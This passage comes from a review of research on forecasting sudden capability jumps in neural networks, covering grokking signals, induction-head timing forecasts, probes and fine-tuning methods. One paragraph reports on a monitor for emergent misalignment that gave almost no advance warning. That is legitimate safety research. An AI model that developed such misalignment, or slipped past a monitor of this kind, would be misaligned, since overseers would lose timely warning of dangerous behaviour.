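During the same period, updates to the readout favoured the training examples. Chou and colleagues found that this bias was much smaller in versions of the tasks that did not grok. Their results complicate the explanation by Kumar and colleagues, in which features hardly change until the network leaves the lazy regime.

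They also found a case where the encoder got worse during the plateau. Earlier researchers had produced grokking on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by training on only 1,000 images and starting with unusually large weights. In that setup, the critical dimension rose before accuracy did, and a linear probe trained on the activations became less accurate. Under standard training, both effects and the delay disappeared. Two networks can therefore have similar accuracy curves while their representations change in opposite directions, so a warning signal tuned on one would fail on the other.

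### Signals from singular values

Many proposed signals, such as RankMe, are based on the singular values of a network's weights or activations. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (Mehendale and Chopra, 2026) used RankMe's entropy formula to measure the effective rank of weight matrices. In small transformers that grokked between steps 6,500 and 21,000, effective rank fell most steeply about 900 steps after accuracy on unseen examples reached 95%. It fell by about 60% in networks that grokked and by 15% to 23% in networks that only memorised.

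The fall is therefore a good sign that grokking has happened, but it does not seem to be a cause. When Mehendale and Chopra limited the rank of the weights in advance, the networks grokked no sooner, and limiting the rank of the embedding stopped 15 of 20 runs from grokking. They also found that the hidden neurons became more periodic before grokking, but this also happened in every network that never grokked.

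Some other spectral measures appear to give earlier warning, but the evidence for them depends on information available only later. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports an average warning of about 12,000 steps, counted from when the forecast first comes within 20% of the true value. Nobody can identify that moment until the network has grokked. The formula used only runs that grokked and explained about half the variation in the time remaining.

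*Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) includes runs that failed, and its measure of dimension separated them from successful runs 100 to 200 epochs before the jump. But the successful runs clearly cross the proposed threshold only when plotted relative to the epoch at which each grokked. The pooled runs show no evident crossing when plotted against ordinary training time, partly because they include models of several sizes. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) tested a detector on 41 runs, but it chose the cutoff step between early generalisation and grokking after seeing when the runs generalised.

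Howe found a spectral probe with a lead of 34,200 steps, but in a more demanding test it raised false alarms on new runs that had settled into the wrong internal structure.

### Can a signal mark the loss of an ability?

Spectral signals may be more useful for detecting a later failure. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained two standard grokking setups for much longer than usual and found that generalisation could disappear again. One was a three-layer network trained on 1,000 handwritten digits without weight decay. Its accuracy on unseen digits peaked at around step 1 million, then fell to about 50% over the next several million steps, while its accuracy on the training digits stayed perfect. The other, a small transformer trained on modular addition, showed a similar collapse.

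Prakash and Martin's main signal uses only the weights. They randomly shuffle the entries of a weight matrix, which destroys any pattern in their arrangement but keeps the values. Random matrix theory predicts the range of eigenvalues for a matrix of unrelated entries. If the shuffled matrix has an eigenvalue far above that range, they call it a correlation trap. A trap therefore means that the values themselves are unusual, for example because their average has shifted far from zero.

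Neither hidden layer of the digit network had any traps at 100,000 or 1 million steps. By 10 million steps, the first layer had 7.5 on average and the second had one. The overall size of the weights, the share of inactive neurons, the entropy of the weights and an estimate of circuit complexity all changed as the network first learned to generalise, but none clearly indicated the collapse. The share of inactive neurons, for instance, generally kept rising as the network gained and then lost the ability to generalise.

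The traps appeared as accuracy began to fall, so they signal the collapse as it starts rather than predicting it. One plotted layer already had a single trap just before the fall, which hints at some early warning, but no lead time was measured. A second signal, based on the shape of the eigenvalue distribution, crossed its threshold only after accuracy had dropped, and in the transformer it moved in the opposite direction.

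A run with weight decay comes closest to a negative case. It lost very little accuracy, yet it ended with two traps in the first layer and one in the second. A few traps are therefore not enough to conclude that a serious loss is under way. Prakash and Martin also report traps in two open-weight OpenAI language models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, but they do not report that either model had lost an ability.

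### Cost, data and generality

None of these measures requires a researcher to identify a circuit, but some still need inputs for a particular task or even the right answers. Most of the figures for how much compute they use come from very small networks. One sample of the commutator defect takes four forward and backward passes, and Xu took five or nine samples at a time. Taking five samples every 100 steps would add about 20% to the compute used in training. The linear probes used the most compute in Billa's study, about 146 of 231 GPU hours.

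| Signal | Cost | Data needed | Tested on | Runs where no jump came |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankMe | About 1 second per checkpoint in the smallest model | Inputs for the task | Eight small tasks and Pythia models | Collapsed in Pythia-410M, which never mastered the logic puzzles |
| Linear probe | High if repeated at every checkpoint | Inputs with right answers | Eight small tasks | No false-alarm test |
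| Commutator defect | At least 20 forward and backward passes per reading | Training batches | Modular arithmetic, SCAN and Dyck | Rose in two operations that never grokked |
| ILDR | Adds about 41% to training time if taken every 100 steps | Held-out inputs with right answers | Modular arithmetic and rearrangements | Only runs altered after the alarm |
| Critical dimension | No timing given | Inputs with right answers | Modular addition, rearrangements, sparse parity and digits | No false-alarm test |
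| Effective rank of weights | One decomposition per weight matrix | None | Modular arithmetic | Fell much less, but its main fall comes after the jump |
| Correlation traps | One decomposition per shuffled matrix | None | Digits and modular addition | Appeared in a run with very little loss of accuracy |

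## Can a signal say when the jump will come?

General-purpose signals often change before a jump, but the time of the change reveals little about when the jump will come. A forecast has to be made before the jump and give a time, or a range of times, for it. In July 2026, Howe and Dong each published forecasts of this kind for induction heads. Earlier researchers had tried to predict jumps from the first few hundred steps of training or from the training settings.

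### Early oscillations and training settings

In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Tikeng Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried to predict whether a network would grok, not when. They trained small transformers on addition modulo 97 with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. For each combination, they removed the slow trend from the training loss over the first 400 steps and measured how strongly the rest oscillated. A map of these oscillations looked similar to a map of accuracy on unseen examples after 10,000 steps. In one plotted run, the network generalised at about step 7,000, so a correct prediction at step 400 would have come about 6,600 steps earlier.

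A resemblance between two maps is not yet a forecasting rule, and the researchers report no false-alarm rate. High learning rates also strengthened the oscillations without producing grokking. The researchers compared different settings, so the oscillations might add little to what an engineer already knows from the learning rate and weight decay.

The same researchers fitted a curve relating the usual time of generalisation to the amount of training data, and gave up on a run 1,000 steps after the time the curve predicted. Some of their negative runs might therefore have generalised with more training.

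The equation for induction heads in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* does give a time:

steps until induction heads form ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of steps by 23% but raises the number of tokens by 55%. The researchers fitted the equation to 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and the predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986.

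That correlation makes the equation look more accurate than it is, because both numbers include B × C, which varied enormously between models. On models left out of the fit, the equation usually explained 80% to 90% of the variation in the number of steps. For Pythia's settings, it predicts induction at about step 390. But Howe found almost no induction in Pythia models at step 512, so the prediction is too early by at least a quarter of the true time.

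Whether induction heads form at all depends on the training data. The researchers trained 60 models on artificial text, varying how often tokens reappeared and how reliably a repeated token was followed by the same token as before. At the fitted boundary between models that form induction heads and those that don't, the same token has to follow about 89% of the time if repeats make up 1% of positions, but only 20% of the time if they make up half.

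These forecasts can be made before training starts, but they are the same for every run with the same settings. To predict which of two such runs will jump first, a forecaster has to measure something during training.

### Thirty runs with the same settings

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language in which each token influenced the next and some passages repeated. The distance between repeats varied, so the networks couldn't solve the task by copying from a fixed number of positions back. Howe defined the jump as the first time a network's advantage on repeated sequences reached 2 nats in two consecutive readings. With a 2-nat advantage, a network gives the right token about seven times as much probability.

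The jumps came between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Howe's alarm went off when a first-layer head's previous-token score, which measures how strongly the head attends to the token just before, reached 0.10. This alarm and one based on training loss ranked the runs equally well (a correlation of 0.977 for each), but Howe's alarm had a median lead of 975 steps, compared with 50 for the loss alarm. Howe chose the loss alarm's threshold with knowledge of the results, which gave that alarm an advantage. Early improvement in copying was almost uncorrelated with when a run would jump (−0.03).

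The alarm came 825 to 1,125 steps before the jump, so Howe could turn each alarm into a forecast window. Howe used 15 of the runs to set the window's width, aiming for 90% coverage (the share of jumps that fall inside their windows). In the other 15 runs, all 15 jumps fell inside their windows.

Suppose the alarm goes off at step 5,400. The forecast is then

5,400 + 825 = 6,225 to 5,400 + 1,125 = 6,525

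This window is 300 steps wide. Without the alarm, it would have to be 1,750 steps wide to include all 30 jumps, so the previous-token head provides information about individual runs.

Howe then fixed the rule and tested it on new settings, scoring each test once:

| Test | What changed | Jumps inside the window | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First blind test | Wider network, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
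| Second blind test | A new artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |

These are good results, though ten successes out of ten are still consistent with a true coverage as low as 74% at 95% confidence.

### When training slows down

The rule of adding 975 steps works only if the gap between the alarm and the jump is about as long as it was in the original runs. When Howe halved the learning rate, the gap became 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. With either change, a typical gap would be over 2,200 steps, but the forecast window closes 1,125 steps after the alarm.

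Howe looked for a rule that would survive such changes. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 84.3% of the time to the jump, which gives

jump step ≈ 1.19 × alarm step

For the alarm at step 5,400, this predicts a jump at about step 6,430, close to the middle of the earlier window.

Howe found this pattern after the 80 runs had finished, so he or she tested it on five new runs with a different learning rate. All five jumps fell inside the new window, which ran from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step. But that window is wide. For an alarm at step 5,400, it runs from about step 5,990 to step 7,340, which is not much narrower than the spread of all the jumps in the original 30 runs. With only five test runs, the true share of jumps that fall inside the window could also be as low as 55%.

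The alarm came between 73.9% and 89.8% of the way to the jump. That range is less precise than it looks, because after an alarm at step 5,400 it corresponds to a wait of anywhere from about 600 to 1,900 steps. The proportional rule is therefore best for adapting a forecast to a faster or slower run. To time the jump precisely, an engineer would still have to calibrate the window on several runs with the same settings.

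### What zero false alarms can establish

In the first experiment, Howe deliberately blocked 15 runs by giving ten networks no repeated passages and five networks only one layer. None triggered an alarm. This was partly luck. Howe had expected previous-token heads to form even without repetition, but the chosen language happened to be too simple for them to be useful.

Howe therefore designed a "trap" language in which the next token depended partly on the token before the current one. This made a previous-token head useful for prediction even when nothing repeated. In all ten runs where induction was blocked, the previous-token alarm still went off, between steps 650 and 4,400.

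An alarm that combined two signals did better. It went off only when the previous-token score and early improvement in copying passed their thresholds in the same reading, a rule Howe had specified before the test. It raised no alarm in the ten blocked runs. In ten runs that did acquire induction, it ranked the jumps in the correct order and went off a median of 1,900 steps before them. Neither signal was reliable alone, since the copying signal also raised false alarms in two of ten runs. The combined alarm depends partly on behaviour, so it is not a purely internal warning.

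Counting the different experiments together, Howe reports no false alarms in 33 blocked runs when using the appropriate alarm for each language. To see what that can establish, suppose the true false-alarm rate is r. The chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent runs is (1 − r)^n. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time is

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Blocked runs, all without an alarm | True false-alarm rate could be as high as |
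|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 33 | 9% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The ten clean runs in the trap language are therefore consistent with a true rate of up to 26%, and the full set of 33 with a rate of up to 9%. The 9% figure also assumes that all 33 runs test the same thing, but a one-layer network is a much easier case than a network in the trap language, and the alarm was not the same throughout. Even many more easy runs would not have revealed the problem that ten runs in the trap language exposed.

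Nghiem and colleagues scored their monitor for emergent misalignment in a similar way. It raised no alarms in the 12 runs that stayed safe, which by the same calculation allows a true false-alarm rate of up to 22%. But it gave almost no notice, with a median lead of zero steps. Of the 24 alarms in dangerous runs, four came before the model's behaviour crossed the danger threshold, 16 at the same reading and four afterwards.

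### Public language models

Howe looked for the same order of events in five Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters. At step 512, the previous-token score was 0.37, while the induction score was 0.019 and copying was barely better than chance. By the next checkpoint, the induction score had risen to 0.93. In four of the five models, the previous-token alarm came at an earlier checkpoint than the best loss alarm.

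Two models from another family, OLMo, showed the same order. After 8 billion tokens, the first OLMo model had a previous-token score of 0.43, but its copying was still below the 2-nat standard. It had passed that standard by 12 billion tokens. OLMo-2 had a score of 0.22 and no copying ability at 1 billion tokens. It could copy by 21 billion, but those checkpoints are so far apart that the lead could have been anything up to 20 billion tokens.

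Evidence from these models supports the order of events, but not forecasts of when an individual run will jump. All five Pythia models jumped between the same two checkpoints, as expected from their shared batch and context sizes. Howe argues that no public collection can test such forecasts because each has only one run per configuration.

Baherwani and colleagues used ten Pythia runs per size. Nine of each ten come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which varied both the starting weights and the composition of the batches. However, the checkpoints at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000 are too far apart to measure differences in timing between runs that all form induction heads at around step 1,000.

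The same collection could be more useful for abilities that appear later. Baherwani and colleagues tracked attention patterns in it, including that of a previous-token head, but these patterns formed in the same interval as the ability, so they would have provided no advance warning.

### Failures on grokking

Howe developed the scoring method on 466 grokking runs before applying it to language models. The runs used either modular arithmetic or images of handwritten digits, and some included changes that made grokking up to about 100 times faster or slower.

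On digits, an alarm that combined several measurements had a median lead of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay, on new random seeds. It raised no false alarms on networks that had settled into the wrong structure. But it stopped working when Howe changed the training procedure, for example by holding the weights at a fixed size. These changes disrupted the measurements that had prevented false alarms in ordinary runs. An alarm based only on the size of the weights also failed, with its median lead falling to zero.

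A simpler probe of the networks' internal representations kept a lead of 4,400 to 16,400 steps under the same changes, but it was more prone to false alarms. Howe could reduce the false alarms by also requiring the weights to be in a range where earlier experiments had shown that grokking was possible. This combination had a median lead of 12,400 steps. It worked because it used knowledge of what makes these networks grok, whereas the failed alarm relied on patterns in one set of runs.

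On modular arithmetic, no alarm stayed within Howe's limit of 5% false alarms. Some networks that never generalised showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before their jumps. Thresholds fitted on digits failed on arithmetic, and vice versa. The spectral probe with the 34,200-step lead responded mainly to Howe's changes to the training procedure.

These failures make Howe's success with induction heads more credible, because other promising signals had failed under the same scoring method. They also suggest that the success depends on favourable conditions. Researchers already knew what the circuit was, and the previous-token head usually formed before the rest of it.

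### A rate law for new abilities

Dong tries to explain why such a forecast should work. The theory treats a circuit like a crystal, which starts to grow only when enough molecules happen to line up. In the same way, an ability appears when all the missing parts of its circuit line up at once. The rate at which this happens is

rate = N · ν · σ · e^(−βK) − D

Here N is the number of places where the circuit could form, such as attention heads without another job, and ν is the rate of attempts to form it during training. σ is how strongly the data favour the circuit, K is the number of missing parts, β sets the penalty for each missing part, and D is the rate at which partly formed circuits break down.

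If β is 0.23, the value Dong estimates for Pythia, each extra missing part makes the wait about 26% longer. On an artificial task similar to sparse parity, an extra missing part made the wait more than 11 times longer. The law gives the general form of the relationship, but researchers have to measure β for each kind of model and circuit.

One prediction is that the wait before the jump depends only on the parts of the circuit that the network still lacks. To test it, Dong trained networks to compute the parity of some bits and then gave them a harder version that used additional bits. Networks missing three parts took a median of 4,550, 6,225 and 5,412 steps when the complete circuit had three, four and five parts. These medians are similar, as predicted, but their confidence intervals were wide, and all of them included the range from 1,275 to 8,050 steps.

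Dong had also tried a task based on adding numbers, but withdrew the results for circuits with three or more parts. The networks had found a shortcut that needed only two parts however many numbers they were supposed to add, so the experiment had overcounted the parts the task required. This explained why the wait had stopped growing with the size of the circuit.

### Does removing one part remove the ability?

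The theory assumes that a circuit barely works if one part is missing. Dong tested this by removing attention heads from Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The tests covered seven abilities, including copying, counting and making verbs agree with their subjects. In 32 usable cases, removing one part of the circuit left a median of 17% of the ability, while removing a random head outside the circuit left 100%.

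If each part contributed equally and independently, a model would have kept 50% to 83%, depending on the number of parts. All 32 results were below the figure for their number of parts, but ten exceeded the stricter limit of 25% that Dong had set in advance.

Dong's choice of parts weakens this evidence. A head counted as a part only if removing it alone destroyed the ability, and a case was usable only if it had at least two such heads. This selection partly guaranteed large losses. The experiment also measures what a working circuit needs, which may differ from what helped it form, since previous-token heads are also useful for other reasons in ordinary text.

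The method also stops working as models develop backup copies of a circuit. In the final checkpoints of the models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, removing any single head left copying accuracy at about 95%, the same as before. Dong recommends counting parts soon after an ability appears, when there are fewer backups. Counting then helps to explain a circuit, but a forecaster needs to know the parts before the ability appears.

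### Dating the jump in six models

Dong uses the time when the best previous-token head reaches a score of 0.5 to forecast when the best induction head will reach the same score. In five Pythia models, the second time was typically 1.241 times the first. If the previous-token head reached 0.5 at step 600, the forecast for the induction head would be step 745.

Dong fixed this ratio and applied it to six other Pythia models. All forecasts were within 25% of the measured time, and the median error was 5%. The ratio was almost the same, at 1.244, in an OLMo model with 1 billion parameters.

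The precision of these times is doubtful because the checkpoints are far apart. In Pythia, Howe measured a previous-token score of 0.37 at step 512 and an induction score of 0.93 by step 1,000. If Dong's measurements were similar, both heads reached 0.5 between those two checkpoints. Dong interpolated the times, so their ratio would depend on the assumed shape of the curves between the checkpoints. Finding the earlier time would also require the checkpoint at step 1,000, and the induction head had already formed by then.

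A second version avoids this problem by using only the previous-token score at step 512. Its predictions were also within 25% for all six models, with a median error of 12.8%. This version is the better guide to how well the method forecasts, because the score was available before the jump.

Guessing that a new Pythia model will jump when the others did might predict these jumps as well as the previous-token head does. Five of the six test models differed from the models used for fitting mainly in having duplicate documents removed from their training data, and Howe found that Pythia models with and without this change jumped between the same two checkpoints. Dong instead compares the previous-token head, which gave an error of 8.7%, with 200 random heads, which gave an average error of 42.5%. This shows that the choice of head matters, but not that the head improves on a forecast made from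 the training settings alone.

The ratio is also specific to induction. On a few-shot task in which a model has to learn labels from examples, the 410-million-parameter model reached the threshold at about step 3,900, the 160-million-parameter model reached it at about step 12,400, and the 70-million-parameter model never did. All three form induction heads at nearly the same time, so that time alone could not have predicted when the few-shot ability would appear without also accounting for model size.

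### The unproved step

The physical version of Dong's theory assumes that, before the jump, the weights wander enough that their position no longer depends on where they started. Mathematicians call this property mixing. It would make forming the circuit like a rare escape from a valley, but Dong states that nobody has proved mixing for transformers.

If the assumption holds, the wait should be memoryless, meaning that having waited a long time does not make the jump any closer. Dong found nearly memoryless waits on the hardest artificial tasks, but on easier ones all the runs took about the same time. The result on the hardest tasks is consistent with the assumption but does not prove it, since other processes can produce memoryless waits too.

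If the wait is memoryless, an accurate forecast would also be surprising, because the theory gives a ratio between average times over many runs, and individual runs should be widely scattered around it. Dong's explanation is that some runs are faster than others at every stage, so the time of an early stage reveals the pace of the whole run. In one set of experiments, the times of successive stages had a correlation of 0.89. If Dong is right, the previous-token head would be useful because it indicates the run's overall pace rather than the number of missing parts.

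In Dong's experiments with a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, induction heads did not form in any of the 12 runs where repeated passages made up 26% or less of the training mix. At 28%, they formed in four of five runs. Larger batches did not help when the proportion was too low. An engineer might therefore be able to predict from the training mix alone that an ability will not appear.

Whether induction heads formed also depended on when the repeated passages were added. When Dong trained the model on ordinary text for 3,600 steps before adding them, induction heads did not form in the next 4,400 steps, although the loss on held-out text had been falling normally. Resetting the weights that determine where heads attend restored the model's ability to learn in all six runs. A forecast based only on the current data could be wrong if earlier training has left the model unable to respond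 to it.

### When the precursor comes too late

In some networks, the previous-token head appears too close to the jump to give useful warning. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to find a matching item in a sequence and copy what followed it. At step 120, the network had no previous-token heads or induction heads. By step 200, both had appeared as the loss fell. More frequent measurements might show which came first, but the whole change happened within 80 steps.

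The previous-token head can also appear abruptly. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) analysed a one-layer network that had to copy the previous token. With softmax attention, which language models normally use, the best solution switched suddenly at about 300 training examples from attending to every position equally to attending to the previous one. With a simpler kind of attention, the change was gradual.

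The successful forecasts are compatible with this work and with the finding by Baherwani and colleagues that timing varies randomly between runs, although Dong presents them as a counterexample to both. A previous-token head can form suddenly and still form before the induction head. The timing can also be random at the start of training but become predictable once the first part of the circuit is in place. However, the theory of Lavie and colleagues suggests that the signal itself may appear without warning, which would limit the total notice to the time between the formation of the two heads.

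Howe and Dong each worked alone, on models with at most about a billion parameters. Their successful forecasts concern one ability, whose circuit researchers had described in 2022. Howe's work is the stronger evidence that a signal can predict individual runs, because Howe took frequent readings, used many random seeds and included deliberately blocked cases. All 118 language-model runs were small enough for one consumer graphics card, an RTX 3080, so other researchers could repeat them cheaply. To extend the method to another ability, researchers would first have to find a part of its circuit that forms early, then check that this part does not also form in models that never acquire the ability.

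## Do language models hold abilities before they show them?

For most abilities, nobody has identified an early-forming part like the previous-token head. Researchers can instead check whether a model already contains the information or skill that an ability needs, even if ordinary prompting doesn't bring it out. They have done this by training probes on activations, tracking features across checkpoints, and briefly fine-tuning a model to see what it can then do.

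There is good evidence that language models encode some simple distinctions before these appear in their output, though the lag is short in the best-studied case. It is harder to show that a model already had a whole skill, because probes and fine-tuning both involve training and might teach the skill they are meant to detect.

### What a successful probe proves

If a linear probe does well on prompts it wasn't trained on, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form. This doesn't prove that the model uses the information, or even that the model learned it. An untrained network's activations also differ from prompt to prompt, and a probe with enough labelled examples can learn the task from those differences.

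*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports high probe scores at step 0, when a model's weights are still random. In a task where a Pythia model has to work out which of two people receives an object, a probe identified the recipient 93% of the time. Probes for comparing two numbers scored 86% to 89%, probably because they had learned a value for each number from the labelled examples. On tasks like these, as on Billa's number-comparison task, a high probe score later in training is weak evidence that the model has learned anything.

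He and colleagues therefore compared their probes with control probes on the untrained network, the prompt's tokens alone, random numbers, and shuffled labels. In most tests, they also kept prompts with the same noun or pair of names together when dividing the data, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising them. In a separate test for word categories in Pythia's weights, one of 35 categories was detectable only because variants of the same word appeared in both the training and test data.

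### How far the output layer lags

A language model's last operation uses its unembedding matrix, or output layer, which has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. If h is the model's final activations and w is a token's row, then

score of the token = h · w

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The output layer starts out random and has to be trained like the rest of the model. A model may therefore distinguish two kinds of input internally before its output layer responds to the difference.

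For example, suppose the final activations are (1, 1) after a singular subject and (1, −1) after a plural one. The choice between "is" and "are" depends on the row for "are" minus the row for "is":

| "Are" row minus "is" row | Score difference after a singular subject | Score difference after a plural subject | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | −1, so "is" | −1, so "is" | 50% |
| (−0.5, −1) | −1.5, so "is" | 0.5, so "are" | 100% |

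A probe could read the second activation and be right every time in both cases. The model's accuracy rises from 50% to 100% although its activations haven't changed.

He and colleagues looked for this kind of gap in Pythia models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They checked whether each model scored the right answer above one wrong alternative, such as "are" above "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". These are the tasks on which probes started near chance:

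| Model | Choice | Probe, step 512 | Model's output, step 512 | Model's output, step 2,000 | Model's output, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9B | "is" or "are" | 93% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 6.9B | Other verbs, after a phrase such as "by the street" | 95% | 49% | 90% | 97% |
| 6.9B | Reflexive pronouns, such as "himself" or "herself" | 63% | 48% | 90% | 99% |
| 1B | "is" or "are" | 97% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
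| 1B | Other verbs, after a phrase such as "by the street" | 98% | 48% | 93% | 97% |
| 1B | Verbs after a clause such as "that admires the senators" | 100% | 22% | 55% | 79% |

At step 512 of 143,000, the probes were nearly perfect on every verb task, while the models' outputs were at or below chance. On the two simpler verb tasks, the outputs had improved by the next checkpoint, at step 1,000, so the lag probably lasted only hundreds of steps. The checkpoints are too far apart to measure it precisely. With reflexive pronouns, the probe and the output improved together.

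Part of the lag may also come from the scoring. A model that always chooses "is" gets exactly 50%, even if it already prefers "is" less strongly after plural subjects. Measuring the strength of that preference might have shown progress earlier than accuracy did.

Pythia's output layer changed most between about steps 512 and 1,600 (0.4% to 1.1% of training), which is about when its induction heads form. He et al. warn that when researchers use a model's outputs to date an ability in this period, the date may partly reflect when the output layer learned to express that ability. OLMo-2-7B showed a similar peak of change at 1% to 3% of training, but the peak was not statistically distinguishable from chance.

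An immature output layer does not fully explain the gap. When He and colleagues decoded the step-512 activations with output layers from other intermediate checkpoints, the best one scored only 49% on "is" and "are". Swapping output layers helped more with general prediction. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the output layer from step 1,000 reduced the loss on step-256 activations by 1.50 nats, averaged over text in nine languages. Nearly all of this gain came from languages such as Thai and Hindi, though Pythia's training data is about 97% English. On English text, the best swap reduced the loss by only 0.05 nats.

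To test whether the output layer's speed affects the lag, He and colleagues trained models with 31 million parameters, giving the output layer a quarter, one or four times the usual learning rate. The gap between probe and output closed by step 1,024 at the two higher rates and by step 2,048 at the lowest. At step 128, the loss at the highest rate was 1.20 nats lower than at the usual rate, but all the final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats. This is causal evidence, but from only one run per setting. The probe predicted how common the next token was, which is far from a skill. The output layer also held about 42% of these models' weights, compared with about 10% in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, so its speed may matter less in larger models.

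In all the language tasks, the model chose between two tokens, which is much easier than producing an answer. At the end of training, the 6.9-billion-parameter model scored the right verb above the wrong one 75% of the time after a clause such as "that admires the senators", but the right verb was never its top prediction among all tokens. The results therefore show when a model can express a distinction, but they don't show when it can write a correct sentence.

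### Following features across checkpoints

To train a probe, a researcher has to choose a distinction in advance. A crosscoder can find many distinctions without labels. It is a dictionary of features shared between checkpoints, where a feature is a direction in the activations that often corresponds to something recognisable, such as plural nouns. Apart from a constant term, a crosscoder approximates a model's activations as

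activations at checkpoint t ≈ f₁d₁(t) + f₂d₂(t) + …

Here f_i is how strongly feature i is active on a given input, and only a few features are active at once. All checkpoints share the same f_i, but the direction d_i(t) can change between checkpoints. The training penalty pushes the length of d_i(t) towards zero at checkpoints where the feature is absent, so a plot of this length over training shows the feature growing or fading.

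Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints each of Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They found two phases:

- **Statistical learning:** The loss falls quickly as the model learns how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. It approaches the lowest loss possible with that information alone.
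- **Feature learning:** From around step 1,000, most of the features found in the trained model begin to form, some gradually and some abruptly. The directions of most features are nearly perpendicular to what they were before.

Features that peaked later tended to be more complex, but the correlation was only 0.31, and a language model had rated the complexity.

Ge and colleagues also tested whether the features affect performance. They estimated how much each feature contributed to the right answer on tasks such as verb agreement and continuing repeated sequences, then removed the most important ones. Removing a few tens of features disrupted performance, and keeping only a few tens recovered it. For sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns appeared before features marking the end of the phrase between subject and verb.

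That order suggests a possible precursor, but the experiment was not a forecast, because it used data from later checkpoints. Ge and colleagues ranked the features by their average contribution over all checkpoints, and the crosscoder calculates f_i from activations at every checkpoint. Removing a feature, like deleting an attention head, also does not show that the feature's growth caused the ability to appear.

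Some features form too late to be precursors. Features that respond to repeated sequences mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000, long after Pythia's induction heads formed. Features can also change without a jump in performance. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), another study of Pythia checkpoints, found that features continued to shift from detecting particular tokens to detecting more abstract categories after accuracy had levelled off.

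The choice of checkpoints can affect the result too. He et al. fitted a crosscoder to the weights of Pythia's output layer, and 24% of its features were strong early and then faded. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, that share fell to 0.02%.

### Fine-tuning moves the jump to weaker models

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, carried out the first direct test of whether models that still score at chance can be used to predict when stronger ones will succeed. They measured a model's general strength by its pretraining loss, L, and described performance as flat until the loss falls to a threshold E:

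performance = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the score before the jump, and A is how steeply performance rises afterwards. Fine-tuning on the task raised E, so weaker models could succeed. More fine-tuning data raised it further. Snell and colleagues fitted a curve to this effect:

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C are fitted. They then extended the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gave a predicted threshold for models without fine-tuning.

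They fitted the curve using checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters, which had made almost no progress on any of the four tests. They checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters:

| Test | Error in the predicted threshold | How far ahead, in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.041 nats | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 0.022 nats | 3.9 times |
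| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 0.064 nats | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.003 nats | 1.9 times |

Snell and colleagues tested how far ahead they could predict by leaving out the later checkpoints, and they counted a prediction as successful if it was within 0.1 nats. That margin is generous, because in a separate forecast for Llama 2 models on a hard programming test, they converted a gap of about 0.15 nats into an increase from 70 billion to 325 billion parameters. Meta did not release a Llama 2 model larger than 70 billion parameters, so nobody has been able to check that forecast.

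The predictions were also sensitive to which data were used. On CommonsenseQA, leaving out the last checkpoint raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985 nats, and the true value fell outside the method's uncertainty range. Snell and colleagues had drawn two random samples of fine-tuning data at each size. The error was 0.035 nats with only one of them and 1.557 with only the other, and someone making a real forecast would not have known which to trust.

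### Does fine-tuning reveal a skill or teach it?

Snell and colleagues could not tell whether fine-tuning brings out a skill the model already has or speeds up the skill's development. Fine-tuning would be useful for forecasting in either case, but only the first would mean that the model had the ability before fine-tuning.

Some of the improvement is clearly taught. For example, a model can score 2.6% on GSM8K by always giving the most common answer in the training data. Snell and colleagues' formula has a separate term for such easy gains.

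One control is to fine-tune every checkpoint in the same way. Any difference between the results must then come from the checkpoints, although a better checkpoint may simply learn faster. *ZGCM-1* (2026) applies this method to a mathematics and search model. After brief fine-tuning on the same data, the checkpoint from the end of general pretraining scored 36% on a mathematics test, and the one from the end of the next training stage scored 74%. But the last checkpoint went through the fine-tuning data three times and the earlier ones only twice, so the comparison isn't exact.

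Another control is to limit how much fine-tuning can teach. Snell and colleagues found that a rank-1 update, which allows only a very simple change to each weight matrix, moved the threshold on MMLU about as far as full fine-tuning did. Training a short prompt prefix with the weights fixed barely moved it. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) proposes measuring how accessible an ability is by counting how many trained prompt tokens a model needs. On a task that required skipping eight tokens, a single trained token reduced the loss of a 410-million-parameter model from 12.3 to 7.5, close to the 7.1 it reached with 64. For a 70-million-parameter model, one token reduced the loss only from 27.8 to 21.2, while 64 reduced it to 9.8.

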